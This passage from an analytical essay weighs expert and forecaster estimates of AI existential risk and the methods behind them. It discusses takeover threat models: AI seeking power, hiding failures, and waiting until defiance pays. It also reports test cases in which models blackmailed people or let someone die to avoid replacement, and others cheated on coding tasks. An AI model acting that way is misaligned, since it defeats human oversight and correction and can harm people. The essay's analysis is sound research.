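*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, May 2023) is the most thorough attempt to put numbers on these comparisons. It collects dozens of base rates that might bear on superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that is better than people at a very wide range of tasks. The table gives the estimates for human extinction over fifty years. The geometric mean averages the odds on a logarithmic scale, so very low estimates pull it down much more than they pull down the ordinary, arithmetic mean.

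| Class | Range of estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that met a more capable one | 0–67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Defects in consumer products | almost 0–59% | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| AI systems so far | 0–0.10% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Other threats of human extinction | 0–0.06% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Weighted average of the classes | | 3.75% | 0.03% |

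The estimates for species start from the large animals that disappeared after humans arrived. If the relevant newcomers are humans, the rate is 50%. But other intelligent apes have appeared without causing any known extinctions, so Freitas-Groff also divided this rate by the number of great ape species (eight), giving 6.25%, and by the number of primate species (450), giving 0.11%. The same extinctions therefore give estimates nearly ten bits apart, depending on which newcomers count as similar to AGI.

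The right divisor is unclear. Dividing by 450 treats the arrival of a new kind of lemur as comparable to that of superhuman AI, which seems generous to the sceptics. But Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet never controlled the fate of mice. Greater intelligence does not always bring control, and humans may be the exception.

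Humans also took tens of thousands of years to cause these extinctions, and AI might work faster. Freitas-Groff therefore measured time partly in computation, estimating the chance that computers would match all the computation human brains had performed by the time the large animals died out. The estimate was about 25% within ten years and 100% within fifty. Freitas-Groff gave this method half the weight and gave the other half to calendar time, by which a new species causes practically no extinctions in its first fifty years.

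For earlier inventions, the difficulty is that the number of human extinctions is zero. Freitas-Groff used a common starting point for an unknown rate, the Beta(½, ½) distribution, also known as the Jeffreys prior. By the updating rule for Beta distributions given earlier, *n* threatening inventions without an extinction change it to Beta(½, ½ + *n*), and the estimated risk from the next one is

½ ÷ (1 + *n*) = 1 ÷ (2 + 2*n*)

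The estimate depends on what counts as one invention. Counting nine broad categories of threatening technology gives 5%, while counting about 80 separate inventions gives 0.6%. It also depends on the prior, and one that treats every rate as equally likely raises the nine-category estimate to 9%. The record is too short to correct such choices, because even if each category carried a 40% risk, all nine would still prove safe about 1% of the time. Freitas-Groff regards these estimates as something like an upper bound, since they ignore humanity's long survival.

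The other classes are weaker. Freitas-Groff fitted several standard curves to the deaths that AI systems have caused so far and extended them to 8 billion deaths, but none passed a test of fit. For products, the estimates run from 59%, the share of car models recalled within fifty years, to about 1 in 5 billion. Threats such as asteroids, supernovae and biological weapons are a more serious comparison. Freitas-Groff notes that nearly all the evidence for extinction by AI is a persuasive argument, and that people have made persuasive arguments about those threats too. But an AI system might try to kill people and asteroids don't, so the rates for asteroids are probably too low for AI.

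Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to the reference class of species, followed by the other extinction threats. He concluded that the prior for human extinction from AGI by 2070 could be from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with means from about 0.03% to 4%. The calculations cover the first fifty years of superhuman AI, so they match the 2070 date only if such AI arrives very soon.

In odds, the two ends of the range are 1 to 9,999 and 1 to 5, which differ by a factor of about 2,000, or 11 bits. The geometric mean of the estimates is 0.03% and the arithmetic mean is 4%. In odds, these means differ by a factor of about 139, or 7 bits, because they are two ways of averaging the same estimates.

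The formula used to combine reference classes can greatly change the result. Suppose one class gives a rate of 10% and another gives 0.001%, with equal weight on each. Their arithmetic mean is about 5%, while the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to about 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is appropriate if one of the two rates is correct but we don't know which, because a 50% chance of a 10% risk is already a 5% risk. The geometric mean makes more sense if both figures are rough estimates of the same quantity, with errors in both directions. Most people who say they have "looked at the base rates" have probably never decided which of these two situations they are in.

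The estimates also depend on which outcome is being predicted. For the share of humanity's present resources that AGI would come to control, the same exercise gave 5% to 60%, with means of 16% to 26%. One reason the estimates differ by outcome is that governments and companies, which are arguably more intelligent than any individual, already control a large part of the economy without having killed everyone.

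### How this compares with the gap between people

The two camps of 2023 finished 7.7 bits apart, and the median expert and superforecaster in the 2022 tournament were about three bits apart. One person working through the reference classes could therefore produce a range of priors wider than either gap. The comparison is inexact because the 2023 figure covers near-permanent collapse as well as extinction, and both experiments asked about 2100, whereas Freitas-Groff's range is for 2070. The later date makes little difference. At a constant yearly risk, moving from 2070 to 2100 would raise both ends of Freitas-Groff's range by slightly less than one bit and leave its width almost unchanged.

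The comparison shows that a difference over reference classes is large enough to explain the disagreement between the camps. We can't tell whether it does, because few forecasters say which classes they started from or how they weighted them, but the camps' arguments about the burden of proof suggest that reference classes contributed to it. Everyone in the dispute already knows that mammoths died out and that earlier inventions did not kill everyone, so sharing more facts of this kind won't resolve a disagreement about which of them are relevant.

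Critics of base rates call this kind of argument *reference-class tennis*, in which each side answers the other's class with one of its own. Freitas-Groff accepts that this happens but finds the exercise useful because it shows what someone must believe to reach a given estimate. For example, most of the classes don't support a probability of doom above one half, and people who want a high prior have to give a lot of weight to what humans did to other animals. They can then explain why that comparison deserves so much weight, which is better than arguing over two percentages alone.

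### The case against giving a number

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that no amount of care can make these estimates reliable. In their 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic and reject all three for AI.

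A forecaster could use induction, as car insurers do when they estimate a driver's risk from the records of past drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no reference class is perfect and that some fit better than others. An insurer's estimate might change by 20% with a different set of past drivers, which is tolerable. But they argue that the fit is extremely poor for AI, because we can learn nothing from extinct animals or past industrial revolutions about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

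Researchers can deduce the risk from asteroids using a theory, because physics links the size of an impact to its frequency and effects. No similar theory exists for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computation a machine would need to match a human brain, but even a correct estimate wouldn't tell us whether people could control the machine.

That leaves subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as guessing. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the probability of extinction between 0.25% and 12%, a range of nearly six bits within one group. Their written explanations contained speculation that anyone might offer. Because there is so little evidence that could change a forecaster's mind, Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the forecasts mostly reflect the priors people had when they took up the subject.

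Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a good track record would not reveal whether a forecaster habitually exaggerates small risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, the two would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts before the first was 95% likely to have the better score.

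That figure is so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, most of them about ordinary events. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough. Testing people on rare events is therefore more feasible than the example suggests. But it would not settle the matter, because someone who is good at estimating the chance of a bank failure or a dam collapse may not be good at estimating the chance of human extinction.

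Narayanan and Kapoor object only to the use of these numbers in public policy. A company or a scholar can use whatever estimates they like, but a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. They conclude that governments should prefer policies that help across many possible levels of risk, and should not restrict AI development.

Hubinger's statement in September 2026 revived the argument. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, complained that the public takes a senior researcher's "10%" as an expert measurement, when it is mostly priors and judgement. Epidemiologists forecasting the Covid pandemic had earlier outbreaks for comparison, but nobody has anything similar for human extinction caused by AI.

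Tim Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that nobody can test forecasts of extinction by waiting to see who was right. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who studied superforecasters, made forecasting more rigorous by testing forecasts that way, asking for a precise event and a deadline. He is now involved in a project in which AI forecasters also estimate the chance of smaller disasters, starting with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds, which people can observe and learn from. Those forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

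Harford also doubts that an accurate probability would be of much use. In one of his examples, planners at a mainframe maker carefully forecast world demand for computing power. They could have been exactly right and still made bad decisions, because they had not asked whether the computing would happen on mainframes or on laptops and games consoles. Similarly, two people who agree on a 10% chance of AI catastrophe might need entirely different policies if one expects terrorists to misuse AI and the other expects humans to lose control of it.

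### The case for giving one anyway

Scott Alexander defends numerical estimates of unrepeatable events in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argues that people will keep calling such events likely or unlikely, whatever critics say about percentages. A landing on Pluto by 2050 and a trip to the Andromeda galaxy are both very unlikely, but not equally so. Anyone who tries to express the difference in words will soon need a scale, and everyone already knows percentages.

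Alexander also says a probability doesn't have to show how much its author knows. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin that someone suspects is biased in an unknown direction. The number describes the balance between the outcomes, and a listener can ask how much evidence supports it.

Alexander thinks that a person with no knowledge at all should put the probability that AI destroys the world at 50%, and that most people find this absurd because they know quite a lot, including that technologies rarely destroy the world. This argument is weaker than his others, because someone with no knowledge could also divide the future into three cases, in which AI destroys the world, transforms it or disappoints everyone, and give each a probability of one third. This is the classical version of the reference class problem, and a person can't solve it by appealing to ignorance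 alone. But Alexander does not rely on the 50% figure. He agrees that nobody can get a prior just by counting technologies, since AI is more dangerous than a new way of cracking walnuts, and thinks that people have to weigh such considerations informally.

A staff member at the forecasting site Metaculus made a similar argument in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. When they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk, they must have some idea of how large the risk is and what affects it. If they leave out the number, they still rely on this estimate, but it is harder to criticize. Numbers also make it easier to follow a changing situation. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, commentators disagreed about whether it would happen, while the combined forecast on Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February,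 two weeks before the invasion.

The Ukrainian example is about an event a few weeks away, with new evidence every day, so it is little evidence of how accurate forecasts for 2100 are. The more general reply is convincing, though. A government that does nothing about AI is acting as if the risk were small or the remedies poor, and someone should be able to ask how small a risk it is assuming. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made the related complaint that policies which help even if the risk is negligible should also have to help if it is high.

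The defenders don't give anyone else a reason to adopt their numbers. Alexander gives a 20% chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2100, but this only shows readers what Alexander thinks. The critics are right that readers can't tell from such a figure alone whether it is based on a thousand past cases or on a comparison with mammoths.

### Using a range of priors

Some philosophers and statisticians think people need not choose a single number. John Maynard Keynes held in 1921 that practical judgement can't attach a number to every probability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* recounts. Modern versions of this idea represent a person's belief as a set of probabilities, called an *imprecise credence*. The encyclopedia's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each hold one precise prior and update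 it by Bayes' rule. The person reports the whole range of the members' opinions.

Daniel Ellsberg proposed an experiment that shows why someone might want to use a range of probabilities instead of a single number. An urn contains 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet that a marble drawn at random is red than that it is blue. They would also rather bet that it is not red than that it is not blue. No single set of probabilities can justify both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the reverse. Both choices make sense for someone who gives red a probability of exactly one third, gives blue a range from zero to two thirds, and dislikes bets with unknown odds.

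Suppose a committee on AI has two members, one with a prior at the low end of Freitas-Groff's range and the other with a prior at the high end. They see the same evidence and agree on its likelihood ratio.

| Evidence | Lower member | Upper member | Gap in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.01% | 16.7% | 11 |
| Ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming | 0.1% | 66.7% | 11 |
| Ten times as likely if it is not | 0.001% | 2.0% | 11 |

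As with A and B earlier, evidence that both members interpret the same way doesn't change the gap between them in bits. But the evidence for catastrophe makes the committee's range much wider in percentage points.

The width of the range depends on which priors a person includes. Someone who wanted to assume nothing might include every prior between 0% and 100%. Then no finite amount of evidence would change the range, because for any probability after the evidence, some prior leads to it. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*. To learn from evidence, a person has to exclude the most extreme priors, which requires the same kind of judgement as choosing a single prior. It is easier to defend "somewhere between 0.01% and 17%" than "4%", but people with different views of AI would still set the limits in different places.

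A wide range also makes it harder to decide what to do. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units and some safety rule would certainly prevent it. To have the rule, the lower member would accept a loss of up to 0.01 units and the upper member up to 16.7. The committee agrees to adopt the rule if it causes a loss below 0.01 units, agrees to reject it if the loss is above 16.7, and splits if the loss is in between.

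If the rule costs one unit, the committee is undecided but not indifferent. A person who is indifferent between two options will choose whichever becomes slightly better, but cutting the rule's cost from 1 unit to 0.9 would not change either member's vote.

In a thesis on scientific uncertainty, Bradley discusses two of the several rules for deciding which options a divided committee may choose. The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule permits any option that at least one member ranks best, so here it permits both adopting the safety rule and doing nothing. The statistician Peter Walley's rule is more permissive. It forbids an option only if every member prefers the same alternative to it.

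The difference matters for compromises. Suppose a half-measure costs 0.6 units and halves the risk. Doing nothing is better under the lower member and the full rule is better under the upper member, so the half-measure is not best under any member and Levi's rule excludes it. Walley's rule allows it, because it is better than the full rule under the lower member and better than doing nothing under the upper member.

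A cautious committee could instead compare the worst expected outcome of each option. By the upper member's estimate, doing nothing has an expected loss of 16.7 units, while the loss under the full rule is never more than one unit, so the committee adopts the rule. But the upper member's prior then determines the choice, and the committee acts just as it would have with a single prior of 1 in 6.

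The philosopher Adam Elga objects that imprecise credences can lead people to turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose someone's probability of rain is anywhere from 10% to 80%. The first bet loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second, offered straight afterwards, wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But some probabilities in the range count against the first bet and others against the second, so permissive decision rules allow the person to refuse both. Chandler replies in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga's argument falls short, and other defenders of imprecise credences think it asks too much of a rational person.

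Bradley concludes that choosing well under severe uncertainty is difficult whichever rule one follows. For AI, an honest range of probabilities may well include both the median superforecaster's 0.38% and the median expert's 3%. Someone who holds that range disagrees with neither, but still can't say whether to adopt a safety measure that is worth its cost only if the probability is above 1%.

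## How hard new engineering is and how far to trust abstract argument

Some disagreements about AI begin with beliefs that have little to do with AI. People differ over whether a new technology is likely to fail in ways nobody foresaw or whether engineers will fix the problems as they appear. They also differ over how much weight to give a long theoretical argument when nobody has tested its conclusion. These beliefs can move a person's estimate by many bits before they look at any AI system.

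### When engineers get only one attempt

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will give AI systems preferences nobody chose. While the systems are weak, developers can look for these preferences and try to change them. Once a system can kill everyone and resist correction, a serious mistake would leave no chance to try again. Engineers can test their methods only before that point, but the methods have to work after it, on the first try.

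The book compares this problem with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. Nobody can repair a probe after launch, and it has to work in conditions that engineers can only partly reproduce on Earth. NASA lost Mars Observer in 1993, probably because propellant vapour had leaked through its valves, where no sensor could detect it, during the 11-month flight. In a reactor, a small error can grow faster than the operators can react. Engineers had worked out before 1986 which conditions could make a reactor like Chernobyl's explode, and the manuals forbade those conditions, but the control room did not display a value the operators needed to know to avoid them.

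Engineers working on computer security also face an opponent. A bridge can be safe even if one traffic pattern in a billion would expose a weakness, but software with such a rare weakness is unsafe if an attacker can trigger it on purpose. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, draws a similar contrast between nuclear accidents and AI. Nuclear contamination is hard to contain, but it isn't trying to spread, while an AI system with the wrong aims might work against the people trying to stop it.

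Narayanan and Kapoor take the opposite view in their 2025 paper "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades. They also expect organisations to trust a system with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. They argue that a system that dangerously misunderstood its instructions would usually fail at the less important decisions first.

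Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, also think people can make AI safe by trying it out, finding faults and correcting them, as they did with cars and planes. The three founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work. They expect a long period in which AI systems can resist control in some circumstances but not in others. They suggest Microsoft is already in that position, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't take over the world. Problems that appear in this period would give people a chance to change course.

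The two sides partly agree. Yudkowsky accepts that people learn from weaker AI systems, but doubts that they will learn enough. Sceptics accept that nobody would learn from a failure that killed everyone. They disagree about whether failures will stay recoverable until people know how to prevent the worst ones.

That assumption can matter more than how often engineers make mistakes. Suppose developers release ten generations of increasingly capable AI, each with a 10% chance of a serious failure that nobody foresaw. If people can recover from 99% of such failures, the chance of catastrophe over all ten generations is about 1%. If they can recover from only half, it is about 40%, or six bits higher. Past technologies are a poor guide to which recovery rate is closer to the truth for AI, because humanity as a whole could recover from nearly all their failures.

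Having only one attempt doesn't by itself make success unlikely. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon at the first attempt, but earlier missions had rehearsed almost everything except the landing. So the comparison with space travel can support either side, depending on whether working with weak AI systems is good rehearsal for working with strong ones.

### Whether people would learn from a near miss

The draft essay *Wizards and prophets of AI* describes the fear that AI will provide no cautionary example like the Hindenburg or Chernobyl, because the first attack would kill everyone. Soares defends a version of this view in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, arguing that few systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not capable enough to kill everyone, and that developers might pass through that range in a weekend.

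Soares also doubts that people would use a warning well. Covid-19 was a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and Soares predicted that governments still wouldn't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. AI has far richer defenders than that research. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling but pointed to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that turned many people against nuclear power. If a rogue AI system killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, Carlsmith would expect research bans and perhaps threats of war against countries that broke them. Soares agreed that this might be enough, but thought a system was unlikely to do that much damage and no more.

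In the 2021 report, Carlsmith thought people might well contain a series of increasingly serious failures, but he listed several reasons they might not. Capabilities could grow too quickly, safe systems could cost more than risky ones, and a system with bad goals could behave well for years because open defiance wasn't yet worth the risk.

The best reason to doubt the comparison with cars and planes is that AI systems, unlike those machines, might hide their failures. Repeated correction works only on faults that people notice. But hiding failures takes skill, and less capable systems may be bad at it. If they are, developers will catch some of them trying and can study how it happens. The case that developers can recover from failures is therefore much stronger if systems try to deceive people before they can do it well. Nobody can establish from the history of other technologies whether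 that will happen.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report breaks the case for catastrophe into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier premises are true. The product of these probabilities is therefore the probability that all six premises are true. In 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters about the same premises.

| By 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
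|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 90% |
| Versions that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that do but still look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
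| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did. Multiplying the probabilities of the first four premises still gives similar results, 14% for Carlsmith and 10% for the superforecasters. Both thought there was a real chance that AI systems would seek power and do enormous damage.

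Nearly all the difference between Carlsmith's estimate and the superforecasters' concerns what happens after AI systems have caused a trillion dollars of damage. Given that much damage, Carlsmith's figures imply a 38% chance of existential catastrophe and the superforecasters' imply 2%. Part of this gap is about values, since people can reasonably disagree over whether a future in which AI systems hold power must be bad. But most of it is about whether people would regain control, which is also the question that divides Yudkowsky and Soares from their critics.

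By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised the overall estimate above 10% without publishing new figures for the premises. Raising the two premises at 40% to 57%, a modest change, would be enough to double the product.

### Whether multiplying premises makes the answer too low

Soares put the risk far higher, at 77%, by multiplying probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95% for the three steps of a shorter version of the argument. Soares suspected that Carlsmith's figure was low partly because of the multi-step format. Someone who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will tend to give each step a probability near 50%. Six steps at 50% multiply to 1.6% and three to 12.5%, whatever the subject, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two.

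Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the right answer if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Estimating such probabilities is hard because steps often share a cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI capabilities will advance in sudden jumps. If they do, each of three steps towards catastrophe independently has a 90% chance of happening, and otherwise each has a 10% chance. Each step has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying these figures gives 12.5%. The correct answer is 36.5%, because the steps tend to happen together. Someone who took this into account would give the first step 50%, the second 82% if the first had happened, and the third 89% if both had happened.

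Carlsmith agreed that shared causes matter, but replied that some outcomes still require several separate things to happen. It is unlikely that someone will win the lottery and, shortly afterward, be struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, because all three events have to happen. For AI to cause a catastrophe, someone has to build it and people then have to fail to control it, and a person can have independent doubts about each.

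Soares also proposed listing the requirements for survival. If humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture, and these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, then its chance of surviving is only 22.5%. Carlsmith answered that people might survive without one of these things, so the product is too low. That is a good reply, but it also applies to his own argument, because catastrophe could happen even if one of his six premises were false. For example, a laboratory might release a dangerous system by accident. Carlsmith thought such cases made up less than half of the risk.

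The forecaster Eli Lifland raised a related objection in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argued that asking how people could avoid a catastrophe makes safety seem like the default. He would instead ask how they could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, since surviving one dangerous system isn't enough if someone can build another the next year.

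Comparing products with direct estimates gives a rough idea of how large the effect of multiplying is. The superforecasters put the probability of all six premises together at 1%, about two bits above the product of their separate answers. Some of that difference may come from multiplying group medians, which need not match any one person's view. In a survey of 42 people for the essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, the average answers to each step multiplied to 18.7%, while the average direct estimate was 23.2%, or 0.4 bits higher. Soares's estimate fell from 77% to 69% when the argument had six steps instead of three.

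All three differences are in the direction Soares predicted, but they don't show which estimate is better, since people's direct estimates could also be too high. Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77% are six bits apart, and a bias of this size would leave most of that gap unexplained.

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* argues that properly multiplying the probabilities of the steps to catastrophe should make people less worried. If catastrophe requires every step, the risk is low whenever any one step is unlikely. Since people are very uncertain about each step, there are many more ways for the risk to be low than high. By this method, the paper's best estimate was 1.6% for people who had given around 20% when asked directly.

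The calculation doesn't justify using the lower number as a person's overall probability. Suppose catastrophe needs two independent steps, and the true chance of each is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. The risk is then 81% in a quarter of cases, 9% in half and 1% in the rest. It is probably below 10%, but the average is 25%, the same as multiplying 50% by 50%. Someone deciding whether to take the risk should use the average. The lower figure is still useful for deciding what to study, because finding out which case we are in would change the estimate a lot.

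### How much to trust the argument as a whole

A person can accept every figure in an argument and still suspect that the argument is wrong in some way they haven't noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for including this doubt. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

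A person's overall probability of catastrophe is the argument's figure multiplied by their trust in the argument, plus a fallback figure multiplied by their distrust. The fallback is the probability they would give if they learned that the argument was unsound, and it could come from a base rate.

Ord and colleagues had very small risks in mind, such as the risk that a particle collider would destroy the Earth. Suppose a report estimates the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. A flaw rate of one in a thousand is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those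 in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

The formula matters for AI even when the argument implies a high probability of catastrophe. Suppose an argument, if sound, implies a 50% chance. The table shows the total probability under two estimates of the chance of catastrophe if the argument is unsound.

| Trust in the argument | Total with a fallback of 0.1% | Total with a fallback of 10% |
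|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 10.4% |
| 10% | 5.1% | 14% |
| 60% | 30% | 34% |

If two people share a fallback probability of 0.1% and disagree only about whether to trust the argument at 10% or 60%, they end up at about 5.1% and 30%, which are three bits apart. If their fallback is 10%, they end up only about 1.7 bits apart. Trust in abstract reasoning therefore makes the most difference for people whose reference classes suggest a low risk.

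The formula also limits how far ordinary doubt can lower an estimate. The median sceptic in the 2023 collaboration ended with an estimate of 0.12%. Even with a fallback of zero, a sceptic with that estimate could give an argument that implies 50% at most a 0.24% chance of being sound, or about 1 in 400. A general suspicion of long arguments wouldn't usually justify so little trust. The sceptics may have had specific objections, or thought that even a sound version of the argument implies much less than 50%.

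Very high estimates have the same problem. An argument may imply that catastrophe is certain, but have a 1% chance of being flawed. If the chance of catastrophe is 50% if the argument is flawed, the overall probability is 99.5%. To reach the 99.999999% that TechRadar attributed to Yampolskiy, a person would have to be almost certain that the argument contains no mistake.

A mathematician can rely on a proof with a thousand steps because each step is practically certain. If each step in an argument has only a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, there is about a 35% chance that ten steps are all right. How far to trust an argument about AI is a judgement that depends on how certain its steps are and whether its conclusion needs all of them.

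### Thorstad's objection to power-seeking

The philosopher David Thorstad gives a specific reason to distrust arguments like Carlsmith's. They rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any AI system would have power as a sub-goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful but denies that this is enough to predict catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if guaranteed to get away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter. The argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would want power so much, and care so little about people, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

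Slightly wrong goals wouldn't make a system do that. A system that valued green tea a little too highly would be misaligned but hardly dangerous. Researchers have found systems with badly wrong goals, such as an agent that was supposed to keep tomatoes watered and learned to put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see the dry ones. But these were very simple systems, and Thorstad thinks modern language models understand human instructions too well to make such mistakes. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to experiment on, to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

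Some researchers have tried to prove that AI systems would seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that, in a broad class of simplified decision problems, keeping more options open is the best choice under most ways of assigning values to outcomes. An agent that shuts down has only one option left. For example, if an agent must end up in one of three states, including shutdown, and each is equally likely to be its favourite, it will avoid shutdown two times out of three.

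Thorstad answers by imagining that designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like counting sheep and can never leave. With 98 such states and two others, the same counting suggests that the agent will end up in Dreamland 98% of the time. If so, designers have an easy way to make AI safe. But if that is wrong because a clever agent would see that all the ways of counting sheep are much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do. Training also doesn't choose values at random. A decent person isn't likely to harm an old lady just because there are many more ways to harm her than to help her across the street.

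This is a convincing criticism of the theorem as evidence about real AI systems. The GPT-4o example is weaker. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a chatbot's friendly words are little evidence of its goals, because developers repeatedly trained it to produce them. GPT-4o's answer shows that it could respond as a good person would, but a system with bad goals could do the same. Thorstad's replies to the examples of simple systems would be more persuasive with evidence about what capable systems do when they have real power and no sign that they are being watched.

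Thorstad's conclusion also weakens some estimates more than others. Thorstad attacks the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably seek catastrophic amounts of power. Someone who gives doom a 95% chance needs something like that claim. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that some of the systems in use seek power, and Carlsmith gave the whole argument about a 5% chance. Even if nobody has proved the claim Thorstad attacks, it may not be very unlikely.

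In a review of Carlsmith's report, Thorstad gave answers to the six questions that multiply to about 1 in 5 million. By the formula of Ord and colleagues, even a 1-in-1,000 chance that Carlsmith's 5% was right would raise the total to at least 1 in 20,000, which is 250 times higher. Strong objections can justify a low estimate, but one as low as 1 in 5 million also requires near-certainty that the objections are sound.

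### The charge that nobody can test the argument

Barnett and colleagues' more general complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes no predictions anyone can check in time. If its predictions are only about superintelligence, and not about the systems before it, no observation can count against it until it is too late. Barnett and colleagues consider this closer to theology than to science.

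Yudkowsky and Soares cite evidence from existing systems. In tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, and several models chose to let a person die to avoid being replaced. Other systems have cheated on programming tasks or encouraged users' delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares say we should expect this behaviour if training produces strange, inhuman drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and flattery are things people do and fit a theory of humanlike drives better. They add that such behaviour is rare, and that millions of people use AI every day without finding it plotting to kill everyone.

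One reply, in a discussion of *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, is that a system has little reason to attempt a takeover unless it knows it could succeed. If so, both sides should expect weak systems not to plot. This answers the claim that everyday experience refutes the theory, but it concedes part of the complaint, because everyday experience can't support the theory either.

Barnett and colleagues illustrate their complaint with a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be a plot to poison everyone, but without specific evidence nobody would take the idea seriously. We can dismiss it because we know a lot about coworkers, and very few of them are poisoners. We have no similar record of how AI systems behave once they are more capable than people and no longer depend on us. The example therefore shows how to reason from a low prior without establishing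 that the prior for AI catastrophe should be low.

Barnett and colleagues also argue that evolution, which Yudkowsky and Soares use as a model of training, is a bad comparison. Evolution can influence an animal's brain only through its genes, which hold little information and none of what the animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the standard method of training AI, adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think gradient descent is more like human learning, and point out that a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will usually condemn it too. Their argument is a good reason to distrust the comparison with evolution. But the comparison with human learning is also an analogy, and people sometimes learn the approved values well enough to pass every test without holding them.

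The sceptics' theory is also only partly testable. If AI will go through a long period in which failures are serious but recoverable, we should see people notice and fix such failures. Seeing this would count against a sudden jump to unstoppable systems, but it wouldn't show that the fixes will still work on systems able to defeat everyone, which neither side can test beforehand.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 to defend acting on rough judgement. Like people who warn about AI, the engineers who warned NASA against the launch had no large statistical trials to draw on. When doing nothing is also a choice, people have to use the expert assessments they have, even imprecise ones. The comparison supports taking an untested warning seriously, but the engineers had more evidence than most people who warn about AI. They had seen damage to the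 same kind of seals on earlier flights, and they knew roughly how cold weather would make it worse.

### A mathematician who read the arguments

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes how trust in these arguments can change. He recalls having worried more about climate change than about AI, though he knew that very intelligent people disagreed. He had partly avoided the subject for fear of what it might demand of him. He wondered whether he could face his one-year-old grandson without trying to prevent the catastrophe if there were a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years.

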